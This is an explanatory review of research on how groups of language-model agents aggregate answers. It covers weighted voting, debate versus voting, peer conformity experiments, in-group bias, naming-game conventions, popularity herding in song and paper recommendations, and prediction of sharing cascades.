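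In a group of one expert who is right 90% of the time and six voters who are each right 60% of the time, an equal vote is right 79% of the time. The weighted vote is right 90.1% of the time, barely more often than the expert alone. With five or fewer of the weaker voters, the best rule is to follow the expert. Good weights help keep a group from outvoting its best member, but the group gains little accuracy when the other members have little information to add.

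Using a reputation score directly as the weight gives the expert too little influence, because two voters with scores of 0.6 would outweigh an expert with a score of 0.9, by 1.2 to 0.9. Under the logarithmic rule, an agent that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its vote counts against the option it chose. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that if all the agents are equally accurate, and so have equal weights, a plain majority is the best rule.

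#### When nobody knows the accuracies

The weights are easy to calculate if past answers can be checked, for example by running tests on code. Without a check, a system may score each agent by how often it agreed with the majority. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives a formula for the error this causes when a fallible judge rates an expert by agreement. With the majority as the judge, right with probability m, an agent with true accuracy p appears to have an accuracy of:

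mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)

An agent agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong. If the majority is right 80% of the time, an agent that is right 90% of the time agrees with it 74% of the time, and an agent that is right 60% of the time agrees with it 56% of the time. Using these agreement rates as estimates of accuracy reduces the better agent's weight from 5.4 times the other's to 4.3 times.

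That distortion is mild, but the formula assumes that the agent and the majority make independent errors. Suppose a group has two independent agents that are right 90% of the time and three copies of one model that are right 60% of the time. The copies always give the same answer, so they contribute only one opinion, but they are always the majority and each gets a perfect score for agreement. Each of the better agents agrees with them only 58% of the time. The system then gives the copies even more weight.

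A more careful method estimates the answers and the agents' accuracies together. It starts with a guess at each agent's accuracy and calculates how likely each answer is to be right. It then re-estimates each agent's accuracy as the average probability that its answers are right, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. An agent's estimated accuracy can therefore rise when it sides with a reliable minority. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to nine small models' answers to 1,560 questions in mathematics, science, common sense and other subjects. The best model was right 75.0% of the time.

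| Evidence from each model | Equal weights | Weights learned from agreement | Weights learned from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Spread of eight answers | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

Equal voting was 12 points worse than the best model. Learned weights recovered most of that loss, but the group beat its best member only when the method also used the spread of each model's answers over eight attempts. Most of the gain over the best model came from mathematics problems, where that model was relatively weak and another was stronger. The method was also far overconfident, giving its chosen answers an average probability of 99% when only 77% were right.

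In Kohli's tests, the same kind of method did little good. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, and even weights based on known answers reached only 72.2%. All nine judges were between 64% and 72% accurate, so weighting them by ability could help little, and their shared errors remained. In a simulation in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), where errors were independent and judges varied in quality, learned weights raised accuracy from 60% to 73%.

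### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

In a multi-agent debate, each agent answers a question, reads other agents' answers and answers again. After one or more rounds, the agents vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote by comparing a vote on the first answers with a vote after discussion. They gave five copies of a small model seven tests, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense.

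| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent combines the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

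On average, voting without discussion was best for both models. The largest difference was in arithmetic, where five Qwen agents scored 99% by voting immediately and 76% after two rounds of discussion in which each agent read all the others' responses. Discussion helped on some tests, raising Qwen's score from 83% to 86% on common-sense questions and from 79% to 81% on medicine. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger Qwen model on two of the tests, and there voting and the best forms of discussion scored almost the same.

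Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent treats each answer it reads as one more piece of evidence. Suppose an agent starts with the equivalent of three pieces of evidence for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents like itself. On average three are right, so its belief in the right answer stays at 60%, or 6 of 10 pieces of evidence. If four are right, its belief rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. Individual beliefs change but the expected belief doesn't, which makes the process a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy also stayed almost flat from round to round.

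A discussion can make the final vote less accurate even if it leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. The agents have read the same answers, so their errors are more correlated and the effective number of voters is smaller.

The model also shows that discussion helps only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal version in which an agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion. Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, well above the plain vote. That version requires someone to know the right answer, but a reliable check could replace that knowledge. For example, the ten agents with the old program could keep any piece of code that passes its tests, no matter how many agents prefer another version.

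Without an answer key, agents can instead keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority, or sometimes switch to the majority's answer. This raised accuracy after two rounds to about 76%, which recovered most of the accuracy lost through discussion but still did not beat voting before any discussion.

The kind of task also matters. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules on six tasks. Consensus rules did 2.8% better on tasks that mainly require knowledge, and voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks. One possible reason is that several lines of reasoning can reach the same answer independently, while a missing fact can only come from an agent that knows it. Adding agents improved the results, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote made them worse. They also had each agent draft its own solution before any contact, so that the group started with different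 lines of reasoning.

The outcome also depends on how many agents are right at the start. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three agents a logic puzzle that involved choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent answered alone, joined a discussion and then gave a final answer, scored from 0 to 1 by how many cards the agent had judged correctly.

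When none of the three agents began with the right answer, discussion raised their average score by 0.10 to 0.18, with larger gains when their first answers differed. When one began with the right answer, the average rose by 0.10 to 0.12, but in about half of these groups the final average was below that agent's first score. A plain vote would have given the right answer whenever two or three agents began with it. Discussion lowered the average score in those groups, by 0.02 when two agents had been right and by 0.11 when all three had.

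## How readily do language models give way to their peers?

Discussion can make a group's vote less accurate because agents give up right answers as well as wrong ones. To measure how often each happens, researchers ask a model a question, show it answers from its peers and ask again. A harmful switch replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and a helpful switch does the reverse. The researchers usually write the peers' answers themselves so that they can control how many peers agree and whether those peers are right. The method follows the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people judge the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors agree on a wrong answer.

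### Are wrong peers more persuasive than right ones?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four small models 2,500 multiple-choice questions along with answers from six invented peers. The models gave up 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers were wrong, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right.

The paper's title is based on a comparison with a mixed group, where the models made harmful switches 15.6% of the time and helpful ones 32.7%. Unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful rate by 47 points, to 62.9%, while unanimous right peers raised the helpful rate by only 19, to 51.5%. But in the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already led each wrong answer by three votes to one, which left more room for harmful switches to rise and less for helpful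 ones. The direct gap between the two unanimous rates is much smaller, at 11.4 points.

A larger experiment found the opposite order. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested how 23 models responded to peers who all gave the same answer, using questions on general knowledge (MMLU), hard science (GPQA) and factual recall without answer options (SimpleQA).

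| Test | Right answers lost when all peers are wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, seven tests | 63% | 52% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 25% | 60% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | 59% | 70% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | 82% | 94% |

Whether such switching helps an agent depends on how accurate its peers are. Suppose an agent with the MMLU rates is right on 750 of 1,000 questions, and its peers always agree with each other but make errors independent of its own. The agent corrects 90 wrong answers and gives up 75 right ones if the peers are right 60% of the time, but corrects 75 and gives up 94 if they are right half the time. It breaks even when they are right about 56% of the time.

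Wrong peers also make existing mistakes more alike. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 57% of answers that were already wrong changed to the wrong answer that all the peers gave. This lowers the effective number of voters in any later vote.

### What makes a model switch?

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) measured an agent's confidence as the probability that the model, GPT-4o mini, gave to its chosen option. It measured the confidence an agent perceives in a peer as the probability the agent had given to the peer's answer before seeing that answer. This second measure reflects how plausible the agent already found the peer's answer, not how sure the peer sounds.

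Agents switched answers most often when their own confidence was low and they had already assigned a high probability to the peer's answer. With a single peer, they switched 48% of the time on average when the peer gave their second choice, and 29% of the time when it gave their least likely option. The peer's description mattered less, with agents switching 51% of the time when the peer was described as having a graduate degree and 46% when it was described as having a high school diploma.

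Wrong peers can be less persuasive when they sound certain. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, four wrong peers who stated their answer plainly overturned 22.8% of the correct answers on MMLU. Adding a short reason raised this to 24.9%, but expressing great certainty lowered it to 18.6%. One wrong peer overturned 11.2%. Some of the overturned answers were lucky guesses, so the researchers looked separately at correct answers that had withstood a single wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 15% of these on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

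Current frontier models conform too, mostly towards answers they find plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times. They then gave each model pairs of words and told it that other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

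With ten participants, the share of answers going to that word rose by 49 percentage points if the model had often written it unprompted. The share rose by 30 points for a word the model had never written but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

#### Order and format

Cho and colleagues also varied how agents learned their peers' answers. On factual questions, agents switched answers 21% to 22% of the time when they saw counts, percentages, lists of names or separate answers, and 30% of the time when each answer came with a reason. Agents that saw counts or percentages mostly kept their answer if at least half their peers agreed with it, and often gave it up otherwise. Agents that saw separate answers showed no such sharp divide. Agents also switched more when the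 prompt listed disagreeing peers before agreeing ones, although the information was the same.

The researchers then combined the strongest factors in groups of five agents, which answered alone, read each other's answers and answered again. The prompt described the peers as graduates, included their reasons and listed those who disagreed before those who agreed. On a hard knowledge test, the agents changed 63% of their answers, the highest rate for any version of the group experiment on that test. They changed 36% when the prompt described the peers as high school graduates, left out their reasons and listed those who agreed first.

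In the group that switched more, all five agents agreed on the right answer for 29% of questions, compared with 16% in the group that switched less. The second group reached unanimity more often (69% against 54%), but its unanimous answers were right only about 23% of the time, compared with 54% in the first group. Reasons may explain the improvement, since they give agents something to evaluate, but the experiment changed three factors at once. The researchers had also kept only questions on which the model was unsure, so switching was less likely to mean giving up a correct answer. Telling agents to "be agreeable" or "be stubborn" had no effect on how often they switched on this test.

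### Can a model resist bad advice and still accept good advice?

Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompt wordings meant to make models resist wrong peers. Each wording that clearly reduced harmful switches (from a right answer to a wrong one) also reduced helpful switches (from wrong to right). The strongest, an instruction to reflect, reduced harmful switches on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and helpful ones by 15.3. To avoid this problem, the researchers wrote another instruction for the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. This reduced harmful switches by 4.9 points and helpful ones by 10.7.

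Wordings that increase resistance also reduce openness to correction, and when the two are plotted against each other, the results for all these wordings fall close to a single downward line. The wording can change how much a model favours its own answer, but nothing in the exchange shows whether a confident group is right or wrong.

Working through the problem can give a model the evidence it lacks. On MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of right answers kept from 71% to 78% and the share of wrong answers corrected from 63% to 73%. It changed neither share much on subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA, where the models could rarely complete a correct derivation, it did not overcome the trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones.

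The smaller models tested by Qu and colleagues benefited less from reasoning. Reasoning cut harmful switches from 64% to 37% when all peers gave the same wrong answer, but it also made helpful switches rarer. This may be because a model's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation and supports its first answer, even if that answer is wrong. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3.5-27B. Replaying a worked answer before the advice protected right answers but also kept wrong ones from being corrected, whether the prompt presented the worked answer as the model's own or as someone else's.

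### Because the peer is probably right, or because it is a peer?

An agent can follow its peers because their agreement is evidence, as agents do in the cascade model, or simply because they are peers. A switch rate cannot distinguish the two, since six matching answers are good evidence unless the agent has reason to doubt them. To separate them, an experiment has to keep the answers fixed and change who gives them, without implying that some sources are more accurate than others.

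*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models on nine tasks. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer, and some prompts also assigned the model and its peers to groups. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

| Groups | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no meaning | 16.4% | 4.2% |
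| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The colours provide the clearest test because "Group Blue" carries no information about who is right, whereas a model might have some reason to trust one model family more than another. The 12-point difference between the colours must therefore come from group membership. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to about 3 points (8.0% and 4.8%).

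A lone peer with the right answer didn't reliably help the model resist a wrong group, and could make it more likely to give way if that peer was an outsider. Averaged over the three kinds of groups, the model gave way to wrong peers from its own group 16.7% of the time. This rate barely changed when one member of the group gave the right answer, and rose to 21.4% when an outsider did.

A different kind of test varies the reliability of advice and compares the model with an ideal reasoner, who ignores advice that is not worth following and so never loses average accuracy by receiving it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for nine models. Five of them had a range of ability in which advice from a source whose mistakes were near misses lowered their accuracy, however reliable the source was. The largest loss compared with the ideal reasoner was 26 percentage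 points, in Gemma 4 31B. Models can therefore follow advice more than the evidence justifies, though this test doesn't show that they do so for social reasons.

The experiment with missing words is less decisive. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou liken a shift towards words the model had already written to following evidence, and a shift towards new words to giving in to social pressure. But a suggested word may fit the sentence well even if the model never wrote it. The result still shows that a unanimous group could not get these models to choose a word with a very different meaning.

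Besides evidence and the presence of peers, the position of a claim can influence a model's answer. Ni found that a false claim with a supporting argument did the most harm when it appeared before the question, where it raised the error rate from 1% to 67%. A false claim without an argument did the most harm when it appeared just before the model answered. If an experiment changes both the speaker and the position of the advice, researchers could mistake the effect of position for trust in the speaker.

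### Which agents see each other?

When agents can influence one another repeatedly, the pattern of links between them also matters. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents judge whether 448 news claims were true. In some networks, each agent saw the answers of two to six others over several rounds. In others, all answers went to one central agent, either directly or through intermediaries.

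In most runs, a formula set each agent's next answer by averaging its own answer with its neighbours', weighted by stated confidence, so part of the conformity came from the formula. The researchers also ran a version without it, in which agents only read their neighbours' reports. With GPT-4o, groups in which each agent saw two others agreed after 6.9 rounds and were right 71% of the time. When everyone saw everyone, they took 5.0 rounds and were right 76% of the time.

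More links made groups faster and somewhat more accurate. But with the formula, densely connected groups that gave neighbours more weight also made more mistakes with high confidence. An outside observer who used confidence to spot doubtful answers would find these mistakes harder to catch.

In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central agent. When one branch ran on GPT-4o and the other on GPT-3.5, the central agent was right 82% of the time if it ran on GPT-4o and 77% if it ran on GPT-3.5. It also agreed more often with the branch that ran on its own model, even when the other branch was stronger. Copies of one model tend to reach the same answer anyway, so this need not be favouritism.

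### How a group gets stuck

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when every agent in a group keeps responding to the rest. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as cats or dogs and globalism or nationalism. In each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and stated its own, with no memory of its earlier answers.

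Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. The probability that an agent chooses A was close to:

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference, which is positive if it favours A. A group can get stuck on the opinion it does not favour if β is above 1 and the preference is weak enough:

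|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

For β = 2 the limit is 0.27. With h = 0.2, an agent facing an even split chooses A 69% of the time, and a large group that starts evenly split moves towards A. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with B, support for B settles near 94%. With h = 0.3, an agent facing an even split chooses A 77% of the time, and the group eventually moves to A from any start.

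The experiments matched this pattern. Fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B always moved towards renewable energy, even when nearly all of them began by supporting fossil fuels. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, they moved to self-identification from an even split but stayed with biological sex when 90% began with that view. Groups of this model could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

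Temporary pressure can have the same effect as a lopsided start. The researchers took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that always supported one side, and then removed them. On the question about sex and gender, the group kept its new opinion afterwards. No agent remembered the earlier rounds, but the list of current opinions still reflected the added agents' influence.

De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", meaning that the group holds an opinion it would not have reached from an even start. Most of the pairs have no right answer, so the experiment shows how strongly agents follow a majority but not whether they treat it as evidence.

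### How group size changes a preference

Agents can also settle on a shared convention without seeing the whole group. In a naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word, see what the other picked and remember it for later rounds. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents chose between two words and remembered their last five encounters. Each agent gained 100 points if the pair matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Following others is sensible under these rules, because a word earns points only if the partner also chooses it.

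For each of four models, the researchers measured how likely it was to choose each word given every possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to thousands of agents. In groups of 24, interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways:

- **Amplified:** Llama 3.1 agents slightly favoured one word, and the group settled on it far more often than that preference would suggest.
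- **Created:** GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the group settled on "African" more often.
- **Reversed:** Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

An agent makes its first choice with an empty memory, so that choice doesn't show how the agent will respond to later successes and failures. Those responses can favour one word even if the first choice does not, so a preference can appear or reverse.

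Luck matters less in larger groups. A few early matches can settle a small group on either word, but in a large group they tend to cancel out, and the small bias in how agents respond decides the result. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and effectively 100% with 1,000. A test with a few agents can therefore miss a bias that would appear every time in a large system.

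### Whose convention wins in a mixed group?

All the agents in those groups ran on the same model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from one family in a naming game with meaningless labels such as "fmhja". Each group had eight agents of each model, and each model's agents started with their memories full of that model's own label. The prompt offered no reward and did not ask for agreement. Agents could not see who had used which label, so a model's reputation could not influence them.

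In all seven families tested, the group adopted the strongest model's label more often than any other. In groups of two, the group adopted the stronger model's label 67% of the time in the GPT-5 family and 81% in the Claude 5 family, compared with 50% by chance. When a group combined three models of similar size from different families, it adopted their labels 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, so no model clearly dominated.

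The researchers explain the result by how consistently each model repeats the most common label in its memory. They call this its assertion strength, w, and describe the spread of each label by:

growth of a label = share × (w × share − average)

The average is the sum of w × share² over all the labels, where w is a label's strength. For three Gemma 4 models, from largest to smallest, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the group, the values of w × share are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the average is 1.02. The largest model's label therefore grows fastest, while the smallest model's label shrinks because its value is below the average. A label's growth speeds up as it gains share, so a modest advantage in strength often leads to a win. The largest Gemma model's label won 78% of the games.

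Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models repeat the majority label more consistently because they are better at picking up patterns in their prompt. Smaller models answer less consistently, so they drift towards the label they see most often. The group ends up using the larger model's label, although it is no better than the others. The researchers did not test questions with a right answer, where this influence would help the group only if the larger model was right.

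## Do visible vote counts lead populations of AI agents astray?

A public vote count shows every agent what the whole group has chosen so far, whereas an agent in a naming game sees only what its own partners chose. A small early lead in the count can therefore influence everyone who comes later. Researchers can rarely tell from a single group whether this has happened, because the most popular item may have won on its merits or through a few lucky early votes. They therefore repeat the same choice in several separate groups and compare the results.

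### The Music Lab experiment

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the classic experiment of this kind, with 14,341 participants. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided them into "worlds" that all began with the same songs and no downloads. In eight worlds, participants saw how many earlier members of their world had downloaded each song, while in one independent world they saw no counts.

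The worlds work like repeated runs of history, with the same songs and the same kind of participants. The same songs would lead in every world if appeal alone decided success, so if a song leads in one world and fails in another, early choices must have made the difference. The independent world shows how much each song appeals to people who don't know what others chose.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with the songs in a randomly ordered grid and once with a list that put the most downloaded songs first. Showing download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, and the ranked list strengthened both effects. Even so, the most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well.

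### The AI version

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the design with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent went through the recommendation loop described earlier, reading four of 48 songs. The songs came from a music generator, so no model could know from its training how popular they were. A short persona gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music, which made tastes vary within a world. For each model, the researchers set up 17 worlds:

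- **Independent:** one world of 1,440 agents, with titles in random order and no counts.
- **Weak influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, with counts but still in random order.
- **Strong influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, with counts and the most recommended songs at the top.

Two measures describe what the counts did. Divergence compares each song's share of recommendations in an influenced world with its share in the independent world:

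divergence = sum over all songs of share × log(share / independent share)

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical. Suppose four songs each receive 25% of recommendations in the independent world. In an influenced world, one receives 70% and the others 10% each. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.7 × log(2.8) + 3 × 0.1 × log(0.4), or about 0.45. Under strong influence, the divergence averaged about 0.50 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and 1.62 for the other eight models.

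Unpredictability is the difference between a song's shares in two influenced worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Multiplying it by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that would have to go to different songs to make two worlds match. Under strong influence, this share averaged 70% for the models without reasoning and 37% for the reasoning models. Two random halves of an independent world differed by only about 7%. Agents on the same model, with the same songs and instructions, therefore produced very different hits once they could see the counts.

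#### How the models compare with people

Hashemi and colleagues applied the same measures to the original Music Lab data. On average, the models diverged from their independent choices about nine times as much as people did under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. The models varied widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

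All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people, and the models without reasoning were on average more than twice as unpredictable.

The researchers also checked whether a song's later success depended more on its appeal or on the first 30 agents in its world. The table gives correlations between shares of recommendations, where 1 means a perfect match.

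| Population | Match with independent choices, weak influence | Match with independent choices, strong influence | First 30 agents match later ones, weak influence | First 30 agents match later ones, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
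| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.998 |

In Gemma 3 4B's worlds under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' choices almost perfectly. Shared tastes could also produce such a match, but the model's independent choices hardly predicted the later ones at all, so later agents were largely copying whatever ranking the first ones happened to produce. People copied less when the songs were in random order, and their later choices then followed the songs' appeal much more closely than they followed the first 30 participants' choices.

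#### Do more capable models herd less?

Across the 13 models, divergence and unpredictability both fell as general capability rose. Capability was measured by an index of performance in coding, science, problem-solving and agentic tasks. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, the latter just short of statistical significance. For unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline, the correlations were −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence.

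The effects of capability and reasoning can't be separated in these figures, because the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11, and all the models also differed in size and training. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model that scored only 19, diverged more under strong influence than the other four reasoning models. A model that reasons can still consider the counts when it decides. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in its written reasoning in every log.

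#### Do the cascades correct themselves?

An early mistake matters less if later agents undo it. To test whether they do, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the independent ranking. If the later half matches better, the group is moving back towards its own tastes.

Among people, rankings moved closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 influenced worlds. The match between the two rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, rankings moved towards the independent ranking in some worlds and away from it in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

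A strict cascade could not correct itself in this way, because later choices add no evidence. But if agents give their own taste some weight, a good song near the bottom still gains a few extra votes from each batch of agents, and these can add up. The human results suggest that enough people kept judging for themselves. Some models' worlds stayed close to independent taste and so had little room to improve, which may partly explain why herding less did not guarantee self-correction. The experiment stopped after 720 agents per world, so a slower correction remains possible.

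#### How far the results reach

The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. People listened to as many songs as they liked and could download them, while the agents had to read the lyrics of exactly four and made recommendations instead. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a general benchmark and say that only a matching human experiment could settle how agents and people differ.

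The order of the list also affects the comparison. When songs were in random order, people strongly preferred those near the top, whereas most models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. Some of the herding among people in the ranked list may therefore have come from people reading only the top of it. If so, the experiment understates how much more the models respond to popularity itself than people do.

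Every world also contained copies of only one model, and the copies did not talk to each other or gain anything from agreeing. Groups that mix models might behave differently. Most importantly, no song was the correct answer. The benchmark is what agents on the same model choose alone, so a group can depart from it without making a mistake.

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes answers less random, did not reduce herding in the models without reasoning. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. Limited attention therefore explains part of the herding, but much of it remained even when agents could read a quarter of the songs.

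### Choosing which papers to read

Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, let agents choose as many papers as they liked to read in full. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and chose from the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. In five communities of 100 agents, the agents saw no counts. In another five, they saw how many earlier members of their community had chosen each paper. The order of the papers was random in both conditions.

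| Outcome | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once, all five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Papers chosen at least once, average community | 75 | 53 |
| Papers that received 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |

Agents that could see the counts read less widely, both individually and as a group. They made fewer choices, but this does not explain why their choices were more concentrated. When Chupilkin randomly removed choices until every community had the same total, the Gini coefficients barely changed. Agents may have skipped papers because their count was zero, or taken the counts as a hint about how many papers to choose.

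However, the order of preference barely changed. The rankings of papers with and without counts had a correlation of 0.953, and every agent in both conditions chose one particular paper. Counts mostly shifted attention towards papers that the model already favoured. Both rankings combine five communities, which makes them look somewhat more alike than they would for any one community, because local differences partly cancel out.

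In the papers experiment, early leads partly persisted when agents could see the counts. If a paper did ten percentage points better than expected among a community's first ten agents, it did 3.1 points better among the remaining 90 when counts were visible, and 0.2 points better when they were not. But two communities with visible counts differed in only about 11% of their choices, compared with 7% for those without. In the songs experiment, this figure averaged 57% across the 13 models under strong influence. The papers experiment used a newer model, listed the papers in random order and let every agent see every abstract, so it is unclear which of these changes made the communities so much more alike.

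#### Five votes that nobody cast

Chupilkin then tested whether an arbitrary lead could change which papers agents chose. He took 20 moderately popular papers, each chosen by between 10% and 70% of independent agents, and split them at random into two sets of ten. One new community of ten agents saw five earlier selections for each paper in one set and none for the other papers. A paired community saw the reverse. He ran ten such pairs, each with a new random split, to compare the same papers with and without the lead.

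Agents chose papers 60% of the time when those papers had a head start and 14.45% of the time when the same papers did not. The gap was 43 percentage points among the first five agents and 48 among the last five, so it had not begun to shrink after ten agents. Because a head start always went to half of the 20 papers, part of the gap may come from agents choosing papers without one less often when rival papers had one.

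This large effect is compatible with the stable ranking in the main experiment. All counts there began at zero, and the first voters had the same preferences as later ones, so the early leaders were mostly papers that later agents would have chosen anyway. The invented votes went to randomly chosen papers, and the agents could not know this. Shared preferences keep a ranking stable as long as the early votes reflect them, but offer little protection once someone can add false votes.

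A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee quality. The agents' choices correlated only modestly with the papers' citations (0.29 without counts and 0.24 with them) and almost not at all with downloads. Chupilkin treats citations and downloads as measures of attention, so these figures don't show whether the agents or the human readers chose better papers.

### Predicting a cascade from a single agent

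Researchers can run many parallel worlds to find out how a population will behave. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, showed that tests on one agent can be enough if they reproduce what that agent would see in the group. Each group was a network of 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small model. A few agents began by sharing a political post. The others saw how many of their contacts had shared it and decided whether to share it too.

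To predict the outcome, the researchers asked a single agent the same question 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers. From this they estimated f(m, k), the probability of sharing when m of an agent's k contacts have done so. An agent faces the decision again each time another contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is:

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

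For example, if the probabilities at one, two and three sharers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the probability that the agent has shared by the third stage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.57. Repeated exposure can therefore persuade an agent that would probably refuse on any single occasion.

These measurements closely predicted the cascades in the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach at least half of the group. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, which makes the close match less surprising. The more useful result is that measuring only the proportion of contacts who shared a post is not enough to predict an agent's response. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while one that saw 20 of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

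Using one average response for all agents therefore gave wrong predictions. In networks where a few agents had very many contacts, it predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade, but it took 4% to 13% of the group. It also predicted that a post supporting gun rights would not spread widely in a sparse network, but it did. The post spread because agents with only three contacts shared it 82% of the time after seeing one of them share it.

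An evaluation of how easily a model follows others has to match the setting in which the model will work. It can also take many queries, and Baumann and Starnini needed about two million per post. They tested one model with one prompt on four posts, and they told agents to maximise engagement, which gave the agents a reason to share what others shared. Agents with memories, personalities or arguments to read would need further measurements.

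### Moltbook: popularity without learning

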